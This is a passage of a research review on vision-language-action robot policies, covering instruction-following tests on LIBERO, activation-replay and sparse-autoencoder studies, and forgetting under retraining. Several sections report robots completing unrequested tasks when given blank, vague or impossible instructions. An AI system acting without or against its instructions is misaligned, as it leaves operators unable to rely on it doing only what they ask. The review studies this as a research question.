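Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT lost less than ten points on the long tasks but nearly all of its score on LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, did badly on every suite, so how well a policy works without an instruction varies between models.

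These figures measure only success at the task the experimenters had in mind. A policy that scores 10% on LIBERO-Goal might be standing still in the other 90% of episodes, as a service should, or it might be doing something else. To find out, Jang and colleagues took six checkpoints (saved sets of weights) from five model families and started each one from the same 200 LIBERO-Goal scenes. They counted an episode as holding still if the gripper touched nothing, the arm stayed within 5 cm of its starting position, and no task was completed.

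When the instruction was blank, all six models moved in every episode. Five completed one of the scene's ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes, and π0.5 had the highest rate. The sixth, a small model called SmolVLA, rarely completed a task, but its gripper went to the stove first in 198 of 200 episodes. The instructions "do something" and "xxx" gave similar results, except that SmolVLA often moved its arm without touching anything.

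The unrequested task that the robot performed depended on the checkpoint. π0.5 usually put the bowl on the plate, NVIDIA's version of GR00T N1.7 usually put it on top of the cabinet, and a version that Jang and colleagues had fine-tuned tended to put the wine bottle on the rack. They also gave the two GR00T versions impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". The robot moved in all 400 episodes, and it completed some other task in 61% of episodes with one version and 73% with the other.

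### Swapped instructions

A valid instruction can override these default tasks. When Jang and colleagues gave the two GR00T versions the instruction for a different LIBERO-Goal task, the models completed that task in 92% and 96% of episodes, about as often as they completed the original one.

The result reverses when each scene has its own task. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Peng Xie and Amr Alanwar ran OpenVLA-OFT for 21,350 episodes, keeping the starting scene fixed while they swapped or garbled the instruction, and checked which task the robot completed. On LIBERO-Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task, the policy completed the task in the new instruction 97% of the time. On LIBERO-Object, where the arrangement of objects also identifies the task, it never completed the task in the new instruction and almost always did the scene's usual task instead.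 A single policy trained on all four LIBERO suites behaved the same way, so whether a policy follows its instruction can depend on the scene even when the weights are the same.

π0.5 was less consistent. It also obeyed 97% of swapped instructions on LIBERO-Goal, but on LIBERO-Object it did the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. The large share of failures suggests that the instruction and the scene both affected the movement and neither settled it.

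In other studies, the scene influenced π0.5's behavior more strongly. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) changed the object named in LIBERO-Object instructions to another one in view. π0.5 completed the new task in 11.5% of trials and the original one in 69.5%. In a similar test, Fang and colleagues found rates of 5.8% and 66.8%. Differences in the model weights or the choice of swaps may explain why Xie and Alanwar's figures are so different.

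Jiang and colleagues also ran the test on real robots in six scenes. π0.5 completed the task with the newly named object in 5.8% of trials and the original task in 74.2%. GR00T N1.7 did so in 3.3% and 90.8%. The new objects were visible and within reach, and the robot only had to pick up the new object instead of the original and take it to the same destination.

### Moved and missing objects

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, changed the scene as well as the instruction. One of their tasks was to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or a random string of letters, the robot made nearly the same movements as before. When they put a can of alphabet soup where the bottle had been, the robot picked up the soup, although the instruction still named the salad dressing. When they removed the bottle, the arm went to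 its usual place and grasped at nothing.

Moving an object had a similar effect. Even after a small shift, the arm tended to go to the place it had learned in training. Success for π0 and OpenVLA, the model OpenVLA-OFT is based on, fell to zero once the object had moved more than 0.2 simulator distance units. π0.5 tolerated shifts of up to about 0.4 units.

Zhou and colleagues describe the grasps at empty air as examples and don't report how often they happened. Fei and colleagues support the general point, finding that several policies coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target itself moved. But success fell almost to zero when every camera image was blacked out, so the policies were not replaying movements blindly. They needed to see a familiar scene but made poor use of the objects' positions in it.

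Fang and colleagues instead removed an object that the task didn't need. They gave policies new instructions in familiar scenes and took away the object the robot had learned to pick up there. Average success at the new tasks rose from 20% to 40%. Seeing the familiar object had evidently led the policies to reach for it. On its own, this result would also fit an agent that wants the familiar object and follows instructions only when it can't have it, but such an agent should not close its gripper on an empty patch of table.

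### How the scene becomes the prompt

A policy trained on thousands of instructions can learn to ignore them, mainly because in many datasets the instructions add no information. People usually collect robot data by setting up a scene and recording the same task in it repeatedly. If a policy has only seen a certain cabinet when the task was to open it, it can work out the task from the image.

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues tested how well a policy could perform simulated tabletop tasks from images alone. They hid the instructions throughout training, so the policy could not have learned to use them. Across 24 tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, it succeeded in 44.6% of episodes, compared with 47.8% for the same design trained with language.

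The argument can be made exact with information theory. Let g be the instruction, o the observation and a the action, as before. The most that the instruction can add to a prediction of the action, once the policy has seen the scene, is

I(a; g | o) = H(g | o) − H(g | o, a) ≤ H(g | o)

where H(g | o) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. With ten equally common tasks in one scene, as in LIBERO-Goal, the limit is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If 95% of the recordings in a scene show one task and 5% show another, it is about 0.29 bits. If every recording shows the same task, it is zero.

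*APT* (2026) draws out what this means for training. If H(g | o) is at most ε, then the best possible losses satisfy

L(with instruction) ≤ L(scene only) ≤ L(with instruction) + ε

A policy that ignores every instruction therefore incurs a penalty of at most ε. *APT* argues that training will tend to find this solution first because it is simpler. The scene then serves as the prompt, much as Gato could infer which game to play from the Atari screen alone.

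The effect is weaker in more varied data. Lian and colleagues also trained on two large collections of real-robot recordings, where the policy without instructions reached a loss of 0.13 and the one with instructions reached 0.08. They call these losses comparable, but the first is about 60% higher, so the instructions evidently helped somewhat.

The way VLAs receive their inputs may add to the problem, because one recording can contain hundreds or thousands of images but usually comes with a single sentence. *LA4VLA* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained a small VLA on short movements such as "move upward to approach the target", then kept the instruction fixed and changed the picture. The predicted movement went the right way in 98% of cases with the matching picture, in 63% with no picture, and in 35%, worse than chance, with a picture from a movement in the opposite direction.

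Predictability doesn't fully explain why policies ignore their instructions. Xie and Alanwar tried to cause this deliberately by painting a coloured square in the corner of every LIBERO-Goal training image, with one colour for each task, so that the policy could identify the task without the sentence. It still followed 92% of swapped instructions, against 93% for a policy trained without squares. The model could already use language when this training began, so it had little to gain from learning what the colours meant. When two cues both identify the task, the network seems to rely on the one it can already use, which on LIBERO-Object is the layout.

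The opposite shortcut also occurs. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested policies on rearranged scenes and found that GR00T N1.6 followed instructions about position ("top" or "bottom") every time but those about colour only 5% of the time. The word "red" made it move down, wherever the red object was. The policy responds to its prompt, but it has again learned something closer to a habit than to a goal.

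### Training remedies

If the problem comes from scenes that have only one task, the obvious fix is to record several tasks in each scene. A few demonstrations of the added tasks can be enough. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task in a real scene and varied the number of demonstrations of alternative tasks. Success at putting a cup in a basket rose from zero in ten attempts with no demonstrations of that task to eight in ten with two. These samples are small, and on another task two demonstrations raised success only from zero to two in ten.

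Recording new data is expensive, so other remedies use existing recordings. *LangForce* trains the policy to predict actions both with and without the instruction. It also adds a reward when the network's summary of the action makes the instruction easier to guess than it is from the image alone. This raised the success rate from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark that looks unlike the training data, and from 59.2% to 80.8% on a real arm that had to pick out the right vegetable.

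Fang and colleagues instead correct the movement at run time. They compute one action with the instruction and one without, and exaggerate the difference:

a = a(o) + ω · (a(o, g) − a(o))

Suppose the policy would move the arm 2 cm to the left given only the scene, and 1 cm to the right given the instruction as well. With ω = 1.5, this 3 cm change becomes 4.5 cm, so the arm moves 2.5 cm to the right. On new instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes, the best version of this method raised π0.5's success rate from 13.2% to 21.7%. The rate at which the robot completed the old task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%, so the robot often stopped doing the old task without succeeding at the new one.

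Lin and colleagues pretrained a policy to predict movements from instructions and joint positions, without images. Together with ordinary pretraining, this raised success on real tasks by 45 percentage points over a policy with no robot pretraining. That figure measures success on assigned tasks, so it is only indirect evidence that the robot would obey if its instruction were swapped for another.

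None of these methods teaches a policy to wait. Jang and colleagues tried the simplest approach, adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction, but it didn't stop any of the six checkpoints. With three of them, the robot completed more unrequested tasks than before. They had more success with a separate check that held the arm still if the policy's first movement was almost the same as the one for a blank instruction. This worked well for five checkpoints but failed for π0.5, where it blocked 22% of genuine instructions and let 34% of the "xxx" episodes through.

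They also fine-tuned GR00T on data in which 15% of the instructions were blank, vague or random and the correct response was to hold still. In 1,800 episodes with such instructions, the three resulting policies never completed a task, though two of them often let the arm drift by more than 5 cm. All three still followed ordinary instructions. But when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, each completed some other task in 66% to 70% of episodes, so they had not learned to check whether a task was possible.

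The effect of blanking out instructions during training depends heavily on the target movement. Fang and colleagues also blanked out instructions at random, but kept the demonstrated movement as the correct response. Success on new instructions in one group of tests fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, presumably because the policy learned to act without instructions.

### A faulty service, but not yet a goal

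A robot that puts a bowl on a plate when nobody has asked for it does not have a clean service interface. Software outside the network could partly fix this by blocking movement while the instruction is blank. But "do something" and "xxx" would still pass this filter, and π0.5 completed a task in 180 of 200 episodes with the first and 173 of 200 with the second. Someone would also have to check that every instruction is meant for the robot and possible in the scene. The robot system as a whole might then behave like a service, even though the policy inside it does not.

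The case that the policy has its own goal is much weaker. A persistent goal should survive a new prompt, but on LIBERO-Goal the policies stop doing their default tasks as soon as someone gives a valid instruction. The defaults persist more on LIBERO-Object, where each scene has a different target. But the only goal that would cover all of those targets is to do whatever people did in the current scene, which only describes a habit. Jang and colleagues also found that the same policy, started from the same scene, often did different things when only the random noise in its action generator changed.

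Grasping at air supports the same conclusion. An agent that wanted the salad dressing would have a reason to look for it, or at least to stop. The policy may not have detected that the bottle was missing, in which case an agent might have made the same mistake. But success doubled in other scenes after Fang and colleagues removed the familiar objects, which suggests that policies do detect such changes.

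These experiments don't rule out some kinds of goal. A policy that starts an unrequested task may still pursue it flexibly, in which case the scene has supplied a goal for that episode, much as a prompt does. Tests that record only which of ten tabletop tasks were completed would also miss any goal outside those tasks.

### How far the results reach

Most of this evidence comes from simulation and from models fine-tuned on LIBERO's few scenes, and such fine-tuning is likely to produce habits. But Jiang and colleagues' tests show the same problem on real robots, and there are signs of it outside the benchmarks. Penn PAL Lab's *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* tested a version of π0 in a real kitchen, and *Pi0 Experiment in the Wild Poster v1* notes that the model "can still execute" without a language goal.

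Broader training seems to help policies follow instructions. Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, each with many possible tasks, and it followed far more of its instructions than π0.5 or π0.6 did. The company also gave it instructions that went against its training data, in which robots clearing a table had always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When told to do the reverse, π0.7 did much better than the earlier models. It could also move food from a microwave to a fridge after seeing only fridge-to-microwave examples, although it needed generated images of the next subgoal to do this.

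π0.7's behavior is very different from that of a policy that picks up the same object whatever the instruction names. This suggests that much of the failure to follow instructions comes from narrow data and can be removed by training. But every one of these tests gave π0.7 a clear instruction, so the results don't show whether it would stay still without one.

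## Experiments on the network's internal activations

When a robot arm grasps at an empty patch of table, its network may have stored one movement for each task and used the scene or instruction only to choose among them. A general reaching mechanism could also miss if it misjudged the target's position, so behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right. Several research groups have therefore recorded the activations inside vision-language-action models and altered them while the robot was working.

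A network might hold a separate routine for each task and a selector that starts one of them. Changing the selector should then switch the robot from one complete task to another, and damaging one routine should leave the others intact. If a single mechanism for finding, reaching and grasping serves every task, damaging it should impair them all. A network could also combine a shared mechanism with routines for particular tasks.

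In an early experiment on Gato, Reed and colleagues recorded activations halfway through the network during stretches of episodes from 11 tasks, averaged them over each stretch, and plotted the averages in two dimensions. Stretches from the same task formed clusters, and clusters from related tasks lay close together. But the tasks also looked different, so their activations might form clusters even in a network that processed every task in the same way.

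### What the tools can show

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict something from the activations, such as which instruction the robot received. If the probe works on new episodes, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

Activation replacement tests whether particular activations cause a network's behavior. Researchers record the activations from one run, write them over the activations of another, and see what changes. How they should interpret the result depends on how much they overwrite. If they replace only the activations for a few words, the rest of the computation can still change in response, whereas replacing everything in the last layer leaves almost nothing of the original run to affect the output.

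Sparse autoencoders address a different problem. A single number in an activation rarely has a meaning that a person can name, as *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains, because the network stores many quantities in overlapping combinations of the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It approximates an activation h as a sum:

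h ≈ b + Σ zᵢ dᵢ

Here b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed direction called a feature, and zᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Training keeps nearly all the zᵢ at zero at any moment. Researchers can check when a feature is active, perhaps whenever the gripper closes, and change its strength by adding (α − 1) zᵢ dᵢ to h. Setting α to 0 removes the feature, and setting it above 1 amplifies it.

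The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend partly on its random starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differed only in those weights and were trained on the same language model and data. In one large example, only 30% of the features matched. A close approximation of a network's activations can also lose information the robot needs. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing OpenVLA's activations with approximations that captured at least 91% of their variance cut success from 68% to almost zero at three of the four layers tested. π0.5 lost almost nothing in the same test.

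### Replaying one task during another

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) is the largest study of this kind, covering five VLAs and more than 420,000 runs, nearly all in simulation. It examines whether a policy's activations represent a task, such as picking up the cup, or only a path to the place where the cup used to be.

They let a policy complete task A and recorded its activations at every step. Then they put the robot in the scene for task B, gave it the instruction for B, and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones. In π0.5 they did this in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. At each step they compared the robot's action a with its actions in ordinary runs of the two tasks:

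Δ = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B)

The cosine is 1 when two actions point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, so a positive Δ means the robot was acting more as it does in task A. The main results leave out steps where Δ was within 0.05 of zero.

| Policy | Followed A, near-ties left out (%) | Followed A, near-ties included (%) | Success at B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 2.6 |
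| X-VLA | 99.8 | 39.5 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4 | 77.9 | 5.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 52.1 | 52.1 | 0.0 |

The 6.7% for GR00T comes from a different measure, based on the gripper's velocity. Replacement ruined task B in every policy, but how clearly the robot switched to task A varied widely.

The π0.5 result is weaker evidence about stored routines than it seems. The model's movements depend on the output of the expert's last layer, so overwriting that output throughout the episode amounts to playing back a recording. When Grant and colleagues also reused the recorded movement's initial random noise, the output matched the recorded action exactly. The robot could hardly have done anything except follow task A's path, and it could not adjust to the new scene. This would happen whether the network had separate routines or a single shared mechanism.

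Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's lower figure to its design, in which the action expert repeatedly draws on the vision-language part as it computes. But SmolVLA's software let them replace only part of what each layer passes on, which made the intervention weaker and may also have lowered the figure. The robot followed task A in 78.6% of episodes when they replaced activations in the expert, and in 25.6% when they replaced them in the vision-language part.

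In a control experiment, random activations of the same size made π0.5 follow task A about as often as chance would predict, so the content of the recording matters. In another test, the experimenters mixed the recorded activations with live ones. The robot followed task A in 4 of 35 episodes when recorded activations made up a quarter of the mix, and in 34 of 35 when they made up half. At half, the recording dominated even though the live activations could still change with the scene.

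In one set of runs, shuffling the steps of the recording reduced the rate at which π0.5 followed task A only from 100% to 87%. A high score therefore reflects the general direction of movement and does not show that the robot carried out task A's steps in order.

The same team repeated the replay on a real industrial arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks, where it succeeded in 76% of attempts, and swapped activations between stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl. When they replayed the stacking activations, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 trials, although the instruction named the toy. When they replayed the toy activations, it did the toy task in 18 of 26 trials, and most of the failures happened because the soft toy was hard to grasp. Without replayed activations, the arm never did the wrong task.

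They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording. In 50 of 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position and closed on empty air or on whatever was there. When they swapped two blocks, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. But when the same policy was given the instruction in the ordinary way, it reached for the moved object. The fixed position came from the recording, so this test does not show that the policy ignores where things are when it runs normally. After a recording ran out, the arm went through fragments of the policy's trained tasks at the positions it had learned for them. This is better evidence of stored movements, because the policy was running normally by then.

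### Editing the instruction from inside

A less disruptive experiment gives much better evidence for a selector. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, and π0.5 completed the intended LIBERO-Goal task in only 12 of 150 episodes. They then edited activations in the vision-language part, only at the positions of the filler words, without editing the action expert.

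| Input to π0.5 | Intended task completed (of 150) |
|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 |
| Filler | 12 |
| Filler, with activations from the true instruction | 137 |
| Filler, plus one fixed direction for the task | 113 |
| Filler, plus a random direction of the same size | 6 |
| Filler, plus the edit for another task | 2 |

Here the action expert could still read the scene and produce its own movements. Adding one direction at a single early layer was usually enough to make it carry out a complete task. Similar edits restored 44 of 50 episodes in SmolVLA, 50 of 90 in X-VLA and 93 of 100 in GR00T N1.5. The method failed in OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language part. The test covered only tasks each policy had already learned and included no rival instruction, so it does not show whether such an edit could override a real command.

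Grant and colleagues conclude from these results that the vision-language part selects the goal and the action expert produces the movement. SmolVLA fits that division, since replacing activations in the expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while replacing them in the vision-language part left it stalled. But the division is not sharp, because the expert evidently holds a good deal of information about the goal as well. In π0.5, probes could identify the goal with up to 76.4% accuracy from the vision-language part and up to 66.4% from the action expert.

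### Instructions that the network registers and the robot ignores

Grant and colleagues also measured success rates with the correct instruction and with none, much as in the blank-instruction tests on LIBERO. Each cell gives the two rates in that order, as percentages.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0 / 55.0 | 91.0 / 31.6 | 92.6 / 5.8 | 86.4 / 56.6 |
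| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.0 / 58.0 | 100.0 / 96.0 | 98.0 / 12.0 | – |
| X-VLA | 98.0 / 48.0 | 100.0 / 60.0 | 94.0 / 10.0 | 87.6 / 28.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | – | 93.0 / 70.0 | 97.0 / 0.0 | 83.0 / 67.0 |
| SmolVLA | – | 89.2 / 0.0 | – | – |

Performance again depends most on the instruction in LIBERO-Goal. The exception is SmolVLA, which failed in all 500 LIBERO-Object episodes without an instruction. But a version of SmolVLA trained for MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, succeeded in 82% of easy tasks without an instruction, compared with 85% with one. Dependence on language therefore comes from the training data as well as the network's design.

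Even when an instruction changed what π0.5 did, the policy did not always act on the instruction's meaning. When the instruction was "do not" followed by the name of a task, π0.5 did the task in 29 of 30 episodes.

In each of the five VLAs, a probe on the late layers could nevertheless classify the instruction as correct, blank, negated or otherwise altered with over 99% accuracy. OpenVLA-OFT performs almost as well on LIBERO-Object with a blank instruction, so its activations encode a difference that hardly affects its success. The probe's task is fairly easy, though, since length alone is enough to distinguish a blank instruction from a full sentence. Its accuracy shows that the wording affects the activations, but not that the network understands negation.

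### Two routes from a word to a movement

Zhang, Li and colleagues asked in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (November 2026) why an unaltered arm returns to an object's old position, which replaying a recording can't explain. They tested six VLAs on five LIBERO-Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed.

Their main test separates three explanations. Suppose that in training, the soup was always on the left when the policy was asked for soup, and the butter was always on the right when it was asked for butter. The experimenters then show the policy the soup scene, where the butter is at the back, and ask for butter. A policy that follows the scene goes left, one that has tied the word "butter" to a place goes right, and one that finds the named object goes to the back.

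OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and a model called TurboVLA did the scene's original task. π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 went to the place where the requested object had stood in training. But in similar tests by Fang and colleagues, π0.5 more often did the scene's original task, so it seems capable of both shortcuts.

Zhang and colleagues also kept the instruction the same and swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five of the policies almost always closed the gripper at the requested object's old position. π0.5 usually did so too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

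π0.5 seems to have known more than its movements suggested. Transformers use an operation called attention to pass information between parts of the input, and its strength shows roughly which parts of an image a word is connected to. When the experimenters moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from the bottle's name to its new position rose from 0% to 30%. The vision-language model from which π0.5 was built shows the same shift. π0 and π0-FAST started from that model as well, but had lost the ability before anyone fine-tuned them on LIBERO.

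Attention patterns alone don't show what drives the arm, so Zhang and colleagues blocked the attention connections. In π0.5, an instruction can affect the movement by two routes. Information from the words enters the image representation, where it helps pick out the named object, and the action expert then uses that representation. The action expert also uses the words directly.

Blocking the route through the image reduced reaches to moved objects from 29 of 200 to 0, while blocking the direct route raised them to 64. The starting figure is 29 here because this count excludes moved objects that stood where another task's target had been. When every object was in its usual place, π0.5 reached the right one in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked.

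Blocking connections in every layer puts the network in a state it never encountered in training, so the fall to zero might partly reflect general damage. But damage can't easily explain why blocking the direct route more than doubled the number of correct reaches. More likely, π0.5 can find named objects, but a remembered position often overrides what it finds. Training did not require the network to resolve this conflict, because both routes led to the same place in the demonstrations.

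The team then corrected the movement without retraining. At each stage of generating a movement, they computed the network's prediction v, the contribution v_g of the route through the image, and the contribution v_d of the direct route. They used

v + 5v_g − v_d

in place of v. Across all ten LIBERO-Object tasks with moved objects, reaches rose from 22.0% to 52.6% and complete successes from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on ordinary LIBERO tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. For the milk carton, reaches went from none in 50 episodes to 46. The barbecue sauce showed no improvement, and there the attention had not singled out the named object to begin with.

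These results are hard to reconcile with a separate routine for each task. The same route through the image helped π0.5 find soup, butter and milk, so using it looks like a general skill. The remembered positions are specific to particular objects, but they also all act through one shared route.

### Where language enters the action expert

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026), Wulff and Cangelosi looked for the layers at which the instruction takes effect. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations in LIBERO-Long and altered the instruction for each, using synonyms, more general words, reversed directions such as "right" for "left", objects missing from the scene, or blanks. They then restored the activations that the correct instruction had produced, one layer of the action expert at a time, and measured how much this changed the error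 in the predicted movement.

In GR00T N1.7, the instruction acted mainly in the first third of the expert's 32 layers, in a regular pattern that matched the layers where the expert reads from the vision-language part. In π0.5, the effects appeared in the earliest layers, around layer 6 and again towards the end. The details for π0.5 are uncertain because most come from a fast approximation, whose results correlated closely with those of exact replacement in GR00T (0.95) but hardly at all in π0.5 (0.09). Exact replacement in selected layers of π0.5 also indicated effects in the early ones.

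Language seems to enter the network at several points. If a single switch chose the task, restoring the activations in one layer should have had nearly all of the effect, but it did not. Reversing a direction in the instruction had some of the largest effects, while naming an absent object affected GR00T about as little as a synonym did. No robot moved in this study, and Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration. Their results therefore show where words influence the predicted movement, but not whether they influence it correctly.

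### General and memorised features

Sparse autoencoders show in more detail what the tasks share. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) sorted features into general ones, which respond to the same kind of event in many episodes, and memorised ones, which respond to a particular scene or demonstration. They labelled 30 features by hand for each dataset and trained a simple classifier to sort the rest, using statistics such as the share of episodes in which a feature was active and how often it switched on.

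The classifier labelled 97.4% of the features in the vision-language part of π0.5 as memorised after fine-tuning on LIBERO, and 89.2% after fine-tuning on DROID, a much more varied collection of real-robot recordings with 1,545 tasks. OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Goal alone had the highest share, at 99.6%. Broader data was therefore associated with a larger share of general features, as it was with better instruction-following in π0.7.

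These percentages count all features equally, and a few general features may have much of the influence on the robot's behavior. Four general features in the LIBERO version of π0.5 were active in more than 99% of episodes. One responded to grasping and placing, one to carrying, one to the gripper lining up above an object, and one to the approach to the final destination. When Swann and colleagues amplified the lining-up feature in three tasks, the arm went to the correct object each time and hovered above it without picking it up. When they amplified the carrying feature, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination. In both cases the instruction still determined which object or destination the arm went to, while the feature changed a stage that many tasks share.

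Jin and colleagues tested this sharing more directly. For each of two models, they chose 30 features for their link to an event, such as a grasp, in one LIBERO-Long task. They suppressed each feature during that task and during a different one. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 percentage points on the task used to choose the feature and by 17.3 on the other. In π0.5's action expert, the falls were 24.0 and 26.9 points. If a feature served only one task, suppressing it should have harmed that task much more than the other.

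Equal harm could also arise if suppressing any strong feature made the arm unsteady. In π0.5's action expert, removing a single highly ranked feature usually brought success close to zero. But in two bowl tasks, amplifying one feature made the arm lift the bowl 6 or 7 cm higher on average, and the arm still succeeded in every trial at that setting.

It seems easier to change how the arm moves than which object it reaches for. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* identified internal directions linked to the speed and direction of movement and used them to steer π0 and OpenVLA. When Jin and colleagues used the same method to make a real arm approach red or yellow chips, the results overlapped with those of random directions, and naming the colour in the instruction worked better. The edits that did select whole tasks used activations recorded under the true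 instruction, which may be why they succeeded.

### How separate the routines are

Changing the instruction's activations can make π0.5 complete a task it would otherwise fail, without any change to the part that moves the arm. This is close to how a service in Drexler's sense works. The remembered positions also fit this description, although the service works poorly whenever the object has moved.

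Removing one task from these networks disrupts others, because features chosen for one task turn out to matter equally to another. In a well-designed collection of services, the others would keep working. Grant and colleagues also compared four versions of OpenVLA-OFT, each fine-tuned on a different LIBERO suite. The four models' average activations were almost identical in the middle layers (a similarity of at least 0.998) and differed only slightly in the last (0.973 to 0.992), so even separate training for different groups of tasks had left most of the processing in common.

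The networks also store some things more than once. Grant and colleagues removed single features linked to concepts such as "bowl" or "open" and found no effect in 28% to 92% of the concept-task combinations they tested, depending on the model. Deleting an ability would therefore often take more than removing a single part. The two routes in π0.5 can also produce conflicting outputs for the same instruction, which a clean selector would not do.

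Nearly all of this evidence comes from policies fine-tuned on small sets of tasks, which encourages them to memorise positions. Nobody has yet used these methods to test whether π0.7's new combinations of skills come from general mechanisms or from a larger stock of remembered movements.

These studies searched for instructions, objects, positions, stages of movement and signs of success. None looked for a goal common to all tasks, and none found one. The feature for approaching the final destination comes nearest to a common aim, since it was active in almost every LIBERO episode and responded most strongly to the last step of a task. Probes on GR00T N1.5 could also predict with 96.4% accuracy whether an episode would succeed. Either finding might reflect a general drive to finish tasks, or only a record of progress on the current task. Swann and colleagues did not report steering the final-destination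 feature.

Researchers could look for a feature that tracks an outcome no prompt mentions, such as a closed kitchen door, during both dishes and laundry. They could then suppress the feature and see whether the robot leaves the door open in both tasks. They would still need the jammed-door test to rule out a shared habit. LIBERO's short tabletop episodes give researchers little chance to observe such an aim.

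## What retraining on one task does to the others

The side effects of retraining a generalist policy on one task indicate how closely its tasks are connected inside the network. If the policy were a bundle of separate services, a developer could retrain it to fold towels without affecting how it washes dishes.

Retraining a policy on folding towels could affect its dishwashing in three ways. The policy might lose the skill of washing dishes. It might keep the skill but stop responding to the prompt, and fold towels even when asked to wash dishes. Or its dispositions might change, so that training on careless folding also makes it careless with glasses. Lost skills and lost responsiveness are signs that the tasks share machinery. Only a changed disposition would suggest that a single character lies behind the tasks, and even that would not amount to a persistent goal, since a person can be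 careless without having any particular goal.

### Lost skills

Neural networks often lose old abilities as they learn new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured it on real robot arms. They fine-tuned π0.5 on five single-arm tasks, one after another, with 500 demonstrations of each. They then scored each task from 0 to 100 by how much of it the robot completed.

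| Training | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each task | 100.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 52.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 |
| One model, tasks in turn | 20.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 85.0 | 31.4 |
| One model, tasks in turn, with replay | 100.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 97.2 |

The usual measure of forgetting is backward transfer, the average change in the score on earlier tasks between the moment the policy learned them and the end of training:

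B = average over earlier tasks j of [ S_end(j) − S_learned(j) ]

Without replay, the policy's average score on the first four tasks fell by 81 points, from about 99 just after it learned them to 18 at the end. Yet it learned each new task better than a separate model did, by 11.6 points on average. The tasks evidently shared enough machinery for training on one to help the policy learn later tasks and ruin its performance on earlier ones.

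Replay means mixing some old demonstrations into the new training. Keeping 2% of them was enough to prevent forgetting almost entirely, so the network had room for all five tasks. Without replay, it lost the old ones because the loss on a new task does not penalise changes that harm the others. Separate services would not need replay, because training one would not change the others.

A policy may retain some of the skills it seems to have lost. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained π0 and GR00T N1.5 on LIBERO tasks in turn. The models' resistance to forgetting depended on replay, and without it success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 56 to 76 percentage points. But when π0 was retrained on a task it seemed to have forgotten, it regained its best performance in 6% to 11% of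 the original training steps. A small policy with no pretraining needed 33% to 187%. π0 had trained on another LIBERO task by then and might have learned any similar task faster, so a comparison with a task it had never seen would make the result more convincing.

Liu, Kim and colleagues also combined parts of π0 from before and after it learned the next task. Pairing the newer vision-language part with the older action expert reduced performance on the old task more than the reverse pairing did. Much of the forgetting therefore occurs in the vision-language part, which interprets the scene and the instruction. *Information-Theoretic Constraints for Continual Vision-Language-Action Alignment* (2026) similarly attributes forgetting to damaged links between the network's representations of images, language and actions. The policy may still be able to make a movement that the prompt no longer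 triggers.

Forgetting also depends on how developers train the policy. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, used reinforcement learning in simulation instead of demonstrations. They also used low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA

The small adapters consist of two narrow matrices, B and A, which together contain far fewer numbers than W₀. On three LIBERO suites, success on earlier tasks fell by at most one percentage point on average, and success on tasks outside the training set rose by 3.3 to 5.8 points. Removing the pretraining, the adapters or the reinforcement learning significantly increased forgetting.

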